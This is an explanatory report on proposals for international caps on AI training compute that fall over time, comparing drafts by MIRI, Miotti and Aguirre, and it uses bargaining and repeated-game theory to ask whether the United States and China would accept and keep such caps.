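# Falling limits on AI training compute: would rival states accept them and keep to them?

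## What is a falling compute cap, and who has proposed one?

A falling compute cap is a limit on the amount of computation anyone may use to train a single AI model, which the parties to an agreement lower over time. Some writers call it a ratchet. The idea comes mostly from people who fear that companies or governments will build artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it. They want the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, to agree on a cap and keep everyone else under it too. No such agreement is in force. Several drafts and outlines exist, but their starting caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and most are rather vague about how the cap would be lowered.

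### Measuring compute

Developers produce a model through a training run, in which chips adjust the model's parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it behaves) to improve its outputs. "Compute" means this calculating work, or the chips that do it. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP (a three followed by 24 zeros), according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of that paper estimates that about 30 models had been trained with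 more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4.

Total FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses total FLOP as a proxy for what a model will be able to do, and FLOP per second as a sign of how large a training run a group of chips could carry out. An Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used for comparison, performs just under 10^15 operations per second. About 260 of them, working at half that rate, would perform 10^24 FLOP in three months.

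Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. It also uses compute, often on the same chips as training, but a training cap does not restrict it unless the agreement adds a separate limit. A state could therefore accept a strict training cap and still use its data centres to run the models it already has.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Developers can estimate in advance how many FLOP a training run will use, and a big run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors might be able to find. Compute is still only a proxy. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that training compute does not track every risk and gives no precise measure of how harmful a model may be. It recommends using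 a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Advocates of a cap would go further and forbid any run above it.

### Why a cap would have to fall

A fixed limit on training compute permits stronger and stronger models over time, because researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute yields. They design better model architectures, choose better training data and improve the training procedure. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

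With that threefold gain, for example, states that agree on a cap of 10^24 FLOP must divide it by three every year to keep the permitted level of capability constant, so after *t* years the cap is 10^24 / 3^*t*. If they leave the cap unchanged, the strongest legal model improves as though they had tripled it every year.

| Years after the start | Cap that holds capability level (FLOP) | What an unchanged cap of 10^24 is worth, in FLOP at the starting methods |
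|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^25 |

After three years the cap has to be 27 times lower, at about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If states instead froze it at 10^24 FLOP in 2025, a developer in 2028 could legally train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with 2025 methods. That is well above the level that only about 30 models had reached by 2025.

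But progress does not come at a steady rate. Scher and colleagues point to an estimate that the transformer, the model architecture behind today's large language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Threefold yearly cuts to the cap would take almost two years to offset that. If a treaty fixed the cuts in advance, the cap might therefore be too loose after a breakthrough, or needlessly tight if research slowed. The parties could instead negotiate each cut later, but by then they might no longer want it.

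Cheaper hardware does not change how many FLOP a model needs, but it lets more people afford a given number of FLOP. Lowering the cap also puts the smallest forbidden run within reach of more people. Sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, could complete a run of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in about four weeks at full speed, whereas a run at the original cap of 10^24 FLOP would take them two years. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) accept that the threshold must come down as algorithms improve, but worry that the smaller a forbidden run becomes, the harder it is to find the chips that could carry it out.

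### The proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued for a falling cap in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would set a ceiling on training compute and "move it downward over the coming years" to make up for more efficient algorithms. The article gives no figure or timetable for the ceiling. It allows no exception for governments or militaries, and Yudkowsky wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In a note added to an online copy two days later, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

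Later in 2023, before the first global AI Safety Summit, another open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposed a milder version. Its signatories wanted international thresholds on the compute used to train any one model, "with a procedure to lower these over time" as algorithms improved. They also wanted a joint safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, and Yi Zeng, a leading Chinese researcher on AI governance, according to ContentEngine's press release *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*. The letter's core proposals contain no number either. It is also not entirely clear that "threshold" means a maximum; a reader who asked was told, "That is my interpretation, yes."

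In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Andrea Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulation of those above 10^21. The draft's summary says both limits "will need to be lowered over time", but the articles on thresholds don't set the size or date of any cut. The parties would hold a conference in Geneva a year after the treaty took effect, and at least yearly after that, to review the ban's threshold. An international agency would make any adjustments, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. The agency could also lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

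A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), argues for a cap of 10^24 FLOP on the grounds that GPT-4 had already scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam, several heads of AI laboratories expected human-level systems within a few years, and most AI development needed far less compute than the cap would allow. These are reasons for a low cap, but they do not really justify choosing 10^24 over, say, 3 × 10^23. Miotti calls the figure a starting point for an international body to update. That body would be a multinational research consortium, and only it could train models above the cap.

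The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher starting limit in the revised text of *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Countries that host AI systems would impose a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output, which was more than any system had used when Aguirre wrote. A second cap, of 10^20 FLOP per second, would limit how fast a model may run, so the plan covers inference as well as training. Both caps are "adjustable as appropriate", and Aguirre allows that better knowledge might justify raising or lowering them. Algorithmic progress might eventually make a lower cap necessary, or make compute largely irrelevant as a measure, in which case governments would have to regulate by risk or capability instead. The caps are meant to block runaway superintelligence, while liability law and safety standards would cover the systems below them.

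MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed of the set and has three limits. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and would have to train under monitoring. The agreement would also limit post-training, which is further training of an existing model, to 10^23 FLOP. It includes this limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those models, but an agreement can stop people from substantially improving them.

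MIRI's proposal sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP, a little below the scale of leading models in August 2025, to leave what MIRI calls a buffer against algorithmic progress. It does not plan a series of cuts, but a technical body could change the thresholds unless the US or China vetoed the change. A ban on certain AI research is meant to slow the efficiency gains that would make cuts necessary. If that ban failed and efficiency kept tripling each year, the buffer would not last long. In a little over four years, a training run just under 10^22 FLOP, too small to need approval, would produce a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today.

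None of these plans explains in much detail how to decide the size of a cut, but Al Ramiah and colleagues sketch a method. An expert panel would meet regularly to review how models perform on a broad set of capability tests. If a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model had needed, the panel would have grounds to lower the threshold. They concede that the tests are imprecise and that the panel would need a substantial safety margin. They mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of the ceilings that regulators tend to discuss.

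### How far apart they are

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four specify thresholds. Their table lists strict training limits of 10^24 FLOP for MIRI, 10^25 for Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 for both Aguirre and *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and others published in 2025. Miotti has thus proposed two caps that differ by a factor of a thousand, 10^24 in the 2023 treaty and 10^27 in the 2025 plan.

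| Proposal | No training above (FLOP) | Lowering the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME, 2023 | No number | Downward over the coming years |
| *Urging an International AI Treaty*, 2023 | No number | By a procedure still to be agreed |
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24 | Expected; review at least once a year |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Adjustable up or down |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25, as an example | Regular revision by an expert panel |
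| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 | Possible, but not planned |

Aguirre's starting cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times MIRI's, a gap equal to a little over six years of progress at a threefold gain a year. If states started at Aguirre's cap and cut it threefold every year, they would take that long to reach MIRI's starting point. The lower tiers differ as much. Aguirre would have developers start reporting their compute at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training outright. The same FLOP count can also describe runs of different sizes, because Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation while the MIRI draft counts in 16-bit terms. Negotiators would first have to agree on a definition.

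Yudkowsky, the signatories of the treaty letter and Miotti all plan to lower the cap repeatedly, and Al Ramiah and colleagues come close to this by proposing regular revisions. MIRI's draft sets a single low cap and Aguirre proposes a high one, and the parties could later change either. None of these plans gives a schedule of cuts with dates and amounts. A government would be agreeing to a starting cap and some way of deciding on later ones.

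### Signing and complying

Whether rival states would sign such an agreement depends on what each government would give up and gain, given the circumstances at the time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, and they outline stages by which the two countries could work up to the full agreement.

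A falling cap is credible if each state will still obey it years after signing and believes that the other will too. Suppose that both states signed three years ago and the cap is now due to reach 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The best model that a compliant state may train is no more capable than the best one it could train at the start. A state that broke the rules with a run of 10^24 FLOP, which was legal three years earlier, would get a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. The same chips would therefore give it a larger lead over compliant states than they would have at the start, and a larger one still after the next cut. MIRI's draft also lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice.

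A proposal may be easy to negotiate but lack credibility. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have ruled out any model that developers already had, which ought to make it easier to sign, but almost all of the reductions would come later. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would require states to give up a great deal on the first day and perhaps less afterwards, provided that the research ban holds. Doubts about credibility can also prevent an agreement, since a government that expects its rival to withdraw at the third cut has good reason to refuse the first.

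## Which states would give up most as the cap falls?

What a government gives up depends on how the agreement shares out each cut. Most of the drafts would apply the same limit to every country, but states start from very different positions, so that limit may take a great deal from one state and nothing from another.

### Three ways to share a cut

Suppose state A has 8 units of compute, state B has 1, and the agreement limits each state's total. The parties could halve both holdings, set a common ceiling of 1 unit immediately, or lower A's limit in steps from 8 units to 4, then 2, then 1, while B's stays at 1.

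| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | A gives up | B gives up | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Convergence, after one cut | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 to 1 |
| Convergence, after two cuts | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 to 1 |

Halving takes eight times as many units from A as from B, but A still has eight times as many left. A would call this fair because both give up the same proportion. B might answer that A's data centres create most of the danger, so A should make most of the cuts, as it would under the common ceiling. The two governments may also care about different things. A government that mainly fears falling behind its rival loses nothing when both sides halve, while one that wants compute for its economy loses half of it.

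Convergence is a compromise, but it is risky for B because A still has four times as much compute after the first cut, and B has to trust A to make the next two cuts. Earlier treaties used other formulas. The naval powers of the 1920s fixed a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, and the ozone treaty gave poorer states a grace period.

States would give up future growth as well as some of the compute they hold today. If B would have grown from 1 unit to 4 without an agreement, a ceiling of 1 prevents it from adding those three units. A state that is building quickly from a low base may therefore object to a ceiling almost as strongly as A does.

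The United States is in A's position and China roughly in B's, although the 8 to 1 ratio is only an illustration. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, says US firms control a large share of the world's compute. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes democratic countries' lead in compute to innovation and to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected the controls to widen the gap in capability if technical trends held.

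China is trying to catch up by making its own chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, while they tried to build their own, and that they were "probably many years behind".

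Negotiators would also have to decide which country computing power counts towards. Chinese companies rent computing power in overseas data centres. An agreement could count those chips towards the country where they are located, the home country of the company that owns them, or China as the user. The choice might change the starting ratio considerably.

### Capping runs or capping chips

Most of the proposals limit the compute used in a single training run but not a state's total. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run, A and B may train equally large models and neither has to give up any chips, but A can train many more models. If one unit is 100,000 H100-equivalents (each with the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100) and a three-month run uses about 260 H100-equivalents, A could carry out roughly 3,100 runs at once and B about 385.

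Neither state needs that many finished models, so most of the compute would go to other uses. A can try eight times as many experiments with architectures and training data, so it is more likely to find methods that get more out of a legal run. If A's researchers were a year ahead, at the illustrative threefold-a-year rate, each of its capped runs would match a run by B that used three times the compute.

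A can also run about eight times as many copies of its models, whether for customers, its armed forces or AI research. The research may matter most. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a state with more compute for inference can do more AI research, and a cap on training runs leaves A with that advantage.

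Further cuts do not remove this advantage. After three years of threefold cuts, a legal run needs only about ten H100s for three months. B's shortage of chips would hardly restrict the models it could train, but A would still have eight times more compute than B for everything else. A cap on total chips would deal with the imbalance, but A would bear nearly all of the loss and might want compensation. A therefore has good reason to prefer a cap on runs, and B to ask for a limit on chips as well.

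### The late entrant's complaint

A late entrant, meaning a state that had not trained leading models when the cap took effect, has a more specific grievance. Suppose a leading state trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the agreement, which then sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP and lowers it exactly as fast as methods improve. The late entrant can reach the capability that the cap allowed on the first day, whether it trains its first large model in year three or year ten, but it can never match the 10^26 model.

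The cuts make the leader's head start permanent. If the limit stayed at 10^24 FLOP, the late entrant could match the old 10^26 model after a little over four years of threefold annual gains. Cuts that hold back dangerous new models inevitably also keep the late entrant from matching models that the leader already runs.

How much this matters depends on where the cap starts. Under Aguirre's high cap, a late entrant with enough money and chips could have matched any model of the time, but MIRI's low cap would prevent it from matching dozens of models. Open release also weakens the complaint, since a late entrant may still be able to download and run a model it is no longer allowed to build. But developers keep other models private, and they can charge for access or refuse it.

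The leading states could retire their older models, which would make the limit equal in practice for leaders and late entrants. The leaders' companies would lose products they have already paid to develop, and other states would need a way to check that nobody had kept a copy. The leaders could instead guarantee everyone access to the models, but late entrants would then depend on a supplier that might cut them off.

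Or they could reply that they have stopped too, and that a late entrant gains as much as anyone from stopping if stronger models might kill everyone. This is a good argument to a government that believes in the danger, but one that doubts the danger will mainly notice that it has to stay behind.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is an obvious comparison. It recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, though the five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later.

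Like the nuclear treaty, a falling cap that exempts older models would divide states by a date. Access to chips or to running models would take the place of access to reactors, and a promise that the leaders would eventually retire their models would resemble Article VI. But the cap would be less unequal in one respect, because from the first day it would bind every new model the leaders trained, whereas the treaty did not forbid the five from building more and better warheads.

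Nearly every state still joined the nuclear treaty, so governments will evidently accept an unequal deal if it offers them something and they do not expect their neighbours to arm. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb in 1964. India tested its own device in 1974. An AI agreement might meet similar resistance from a late entrant whose rival owns a strong older model.

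The nuclear treaty favoured China. A cap on training runs would put China on the favoured side again, as one of the states with strong older models. But it would be the weaker party in total compute, so it could plausibly argue as either a favoured or a disadvantaged state.

### What other states want

India's public position on AI includes a similar complaint. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were most lacking. A falling cap would let India keep buying chips but limit what it may eventually build with them.

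The Gulf states have money and energy and want to host data centres. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A cap on the size of single training runs would probably spare most of that business, because the campus could still sell inference, but a cap on total chips could ruin it. India and the Emirates might therefore want different things from a treaty, although both have few leading models.

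Both also have reason to be wary of limits designed by the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion capped compute exports to most countries, a step CNAS calls unprecedented. It would have limited India and the Gulf states, among others, while American companies could keep building at home. The US government has since withdrawn the framework, but late entrants have seen that the country that controls the chips can design a limit that restricts others more than itself.

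China speaks as an advocate for countries in this position. On 16 November 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and objected to ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). In September, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI (*米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, Xinhua, 2026). China gives up little by making such statements now, but they would be awkward to reconcile with a treaty in which two powers set a limit for everyone else.

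### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After their talks in autumn 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced nothing that would limit anyone's training compute. They had a modest precedent to build on in the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus's *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation.

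In September 2026 Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first talks on AI within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from the state broadcaster 央视新闻. Xi visited Washington the same week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the result was a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American title does not mean that the two sides are negotiating about superintelligence as MIRI uses the word.

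Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November nobody had yet said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

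玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out what the November US-China AI talks might cover. It proposed a common way to classify and grade AI risks, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that does not report them. It also proposed giving more countries a say. Risk grading is the most relevant to a falling cap, because if the two governments cannot agree on what counts as a major risk, they will find it hard to agree that a more efficient training method justifies another cut.

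Describing the American aims on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That article also reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

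Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement, but reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Even on Bessent's account, neither side gave up any compute.

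Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips were still unresolved. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or export controls. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the US-China AI dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would go further than a hotline but would still fall far short of a limit on training.

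ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, on why progress is slow. Kreps said the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### Would China accept second place?

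Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a deal that binds both countries. They wrote in October, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. Their subject is "pacing", an agreed slowdown that need not take the form of a compute cap, but their argument applies to a cap as well.

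The example of A and B shows how such a threat could work. Suppose that without a deal A would grow from 8 units to 16 and B from 1 to 4. B would have little reason to accept a ceiling that held it at 1. But if A could hold B at 1 anyway, for instance by cutting off its chip supply, a deal that kept B at 1 and brought A down would leave B better off.

A would have to drop the threat once B signed, and the terms could not leave B in second place for good. Halving both states' holdings would leave it there. A cap on training runs might too, because A would keep its lead in experiments and inference. Convergence could work, provided B believed the later cuts would happen.

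Amodei wants to coordinate with China without making that concession. The September essay proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside each leading AI company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. Companies would spend more time making their models safe but would not halt training. Amodei expects that a coordinated slowdown could gain time without giving up the American lead.

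The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes that the United States pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". It rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In the example, both states would slow down and A would stay ahead.

If Goldstein and Salib are right, China would refuse any large agreement on those terms, because the controls Amodei wants to keep help hold it in second place. Anthropic answers that the United States has a strong position and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chips that a government hands over to win a signature are also hard to get back if the other side later breaks the deal. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls. The September agreement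 gives Amodei some support, because China accepted an incident channel while the controls remained in force, but China gave up almost nothing by doing so and would give up much more under a falling cap.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which appeared before Amodei's essays, criticises the belief behind the controls, common among US policymakers, that the first country to build something like human-level AI wins everything. If that belief is wrong, China would lose less by coming second and the United States would risk less by making concessions. But this would not help much unless both governments were persuaded, and in September, ABC News reported, Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins".

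A threat might also harden China's position. In a Townhall opinion column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single remark, but it suggests how some people in Beijing might interpret an American offer of arms control, particularly one with a threat attached.

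Recent US actions also do not fit Goldstein and Salib's plan very well. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent defended the curbs as proper restrictions and did not present them as pressure that would end if China agreed to slow down. If the United States restricts China's compute whether or not it signs, the threat of restrictions gives China no reason to sign. And if Chinese chips eventually replace the H200s that China's companies are declining to order, the United States will have less to withhold.

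## Why is a promise of future cuts hard to believe?

The convergence deal between states A and B works only if A makes the later cuts it has promised. A may be sincere when it signs. But B knows from the start that A will decide whether to make the second cut when it falls due, and that A's leaders, chips and fears may have changed by then.

### Good plans that nobody carries out

Economists have met the same difficulty in domestic policy. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do badly by choosing the best action at every moment, even if its goals never change and it understands the economy. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. Once houses are standing there, though, its best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the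 government ends up paying for the dams. Economists call the plan to refuse dams time-inconsistent because it was the best plan at the start, but the government has no reason to stick to it once the houses are built.

Scheduled cuts to a compute cap could fail in the same way. Suppose the United States and China agree to cut the cap threefold three years from now. American companies that expect Washington to give way will keep building data centres for runs above the new limit. By year three, the cut would make those data centres an expensive mistake, giving Washington more reason to waive it than it had when it signed. Chinese companies could do the same if they expect Beijing to give way. Each government can also see what the other's companies are building, and may conclude that nobody expects the cut to happen.

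Kydland and Prescott argue that nothing makes later policymakers care how expectations of what they will do affect people's decisions today. The problem arises even when policymakers consider the whole future at every step. In their flood-plain example, a law against building there would solve it, but two sovereign states have no legislature above them to pass such a law.

### When a cut shifts power

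Political scientists call the international version a commitment problem. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states may both prefer a deal to a war and still fight, because one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody can stop it. This can happen even if they understand each other and neither is unusually greedy. In 1914, German leaders expected Russia's military power to keep growing. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans once it was stronger. But the promise was not worth proposing, because a stronger Russia could have broken it and Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with the pressure. Fearon thinks fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders readier to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

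Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives an exact condition for when such a deal breaks down. Two states share a benefit every year, and state 1 is growing stronger. Peaceful bargaining fails if

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > V − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

Here V is the value of all benefits from now on (Powell writes it as B), δ is the weight the states give to next year relative to this one, and M1(t) and M2(t) are what states 1 and 2 could each secure by fighting in year t. The left side measures how much state 1's power grows in a year. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting.

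Suppose the benefit is worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so V is 10. War would destroy a fifth of the total and each state has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 from fighting now. If state 1's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year, it could then expect 7.2 from fighting, which leaves at most 2.8 for state 2. The best offer state 1 can credibly make is all of this year's benefit plus that 2.8 next year, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52 today. This is less than 4, so state 2 does better by fighting now. If state 1's chance were going to rise only to 80 per cent, the offer would be worth 4.24 and state 2 would accept it.

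"Fighting" can stand for any damaging way of using an advantage before it disappears, including an all-out race to superintelligence. A is then in state 2's position, because three cuts will remove its eightfold lead and it cannot be sure how B will behave once they are equal. Powell's condition depends on how far power shifts in a single year, so three moderate cuts are safer than one that removes A's whole lead.

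Patient governments find this harder than impatient ones do. If δ is 0.95 and state 1's odds rise to 80 per cent, the best offer is worth 7.84 and fighting is worth 8, so the deal fails, although it held when δ was 0.9. More generally, the political scientist Dustin Tingley points out that an actor who expects to lose bargaining strength has more reason to choose war the more it values the future.

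### Arguing over a long deal

Patience also makes it harder to agree on terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that each hold out for their preferred version of a deal. The longer the deal will last, the more each state gains from getting its preferred version, and the longer both are willing to wait. In one example, the better terms are worth 20 per cent more than the worse ones and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the average delay is one year, and the states have about a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within that time. If leaders discount the future by only 5 per cent a year, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of two years.

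The starting ratio, the method of counting chips and the size of each cut might govern relations between the United States and China for decades, so both have reason to be stubborn about them. Fearon cites a 1955 memo in which US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. An American official who thinks China is many years behind in chips could easily make the same argument today. The parties could lower the stakes of each negotiation by agreeing on one cut at a time, but they would then have to negotiate again and again.

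A quick agreement on very ambitious cuts might be a bad sign. Fearon points out that states that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, and may sign something vague for other political purposes.

### Can the threat of retaliation hold a deal together?

If one state breaks its promise, its rival can go back to racing, and fear of this may lead both to keep their promises. Game theorists study this with a repeated game in which two states decide each year whether to stay under the cap or race. Each receives R if both stay under the cap and P if both race. If only one races, it receives T and the other receives S. In the hard case, T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and then S. Each year's choice is then a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better that year by racing whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

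Suppose each state keeps to the cap until the other breaks it, after which both race forever. A state that always complies receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that breaks out receives T once and P in every later year, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

T − R ≤ δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating, and the right side is the value of the future restraint that the cheater gives up. For R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18, so restraint holds as long as T is no more than 21, seven times the value of a year of restraint. If the states care much less about the future and δ is 0.5, restraint holds only if T is no more than 5. Slow detection also lowers the limit on T, which at δ = 0.9 falls from 21 to about 11.5 if a rival needs two years to notice a breakout and respond.

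These calculations make a cap look fairly robust between patient states, but they hold T constant, and a falling cap tends to raise T.

### The temptation grows with every cut

A state with about 260,000 H100-equivalents could carry out a training run of 10^27 FLOP in three months, which is 1,000 times a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the cap then fell threefold each year for four years, the same chips could exceed it 81,000-fold.

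The value of a breakout would probably grow more slowly than the FLOP count. In the table, purely for illustration, T is 3, plus 4 for every factor of ten by which a state can exceed the cap.

| Cuts so far | Cap (FLOP) | Largest possible run, as a multiple of the cap | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 1,000 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3,000 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9,000 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27,000 | 20.7 |
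| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 81,000 | 22.6 |

T passes 21 at the fourth cut. If each factor of ten added 3 instead of 4, T would pass 21 at the seventh cut. It would still pass 21 as long as the chips keep working and methods keep improving. If a research ban like MIRI's worked, T would stay the same.

The problem may also start well before the fourth cut. Suppose both governments can do this calculation and know that restraint will fail in year four. In year three they have no future restraint left to protect, so both break out then. If both foresee this, they have no reason to comply in year two either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the states do not comply even in the first year.

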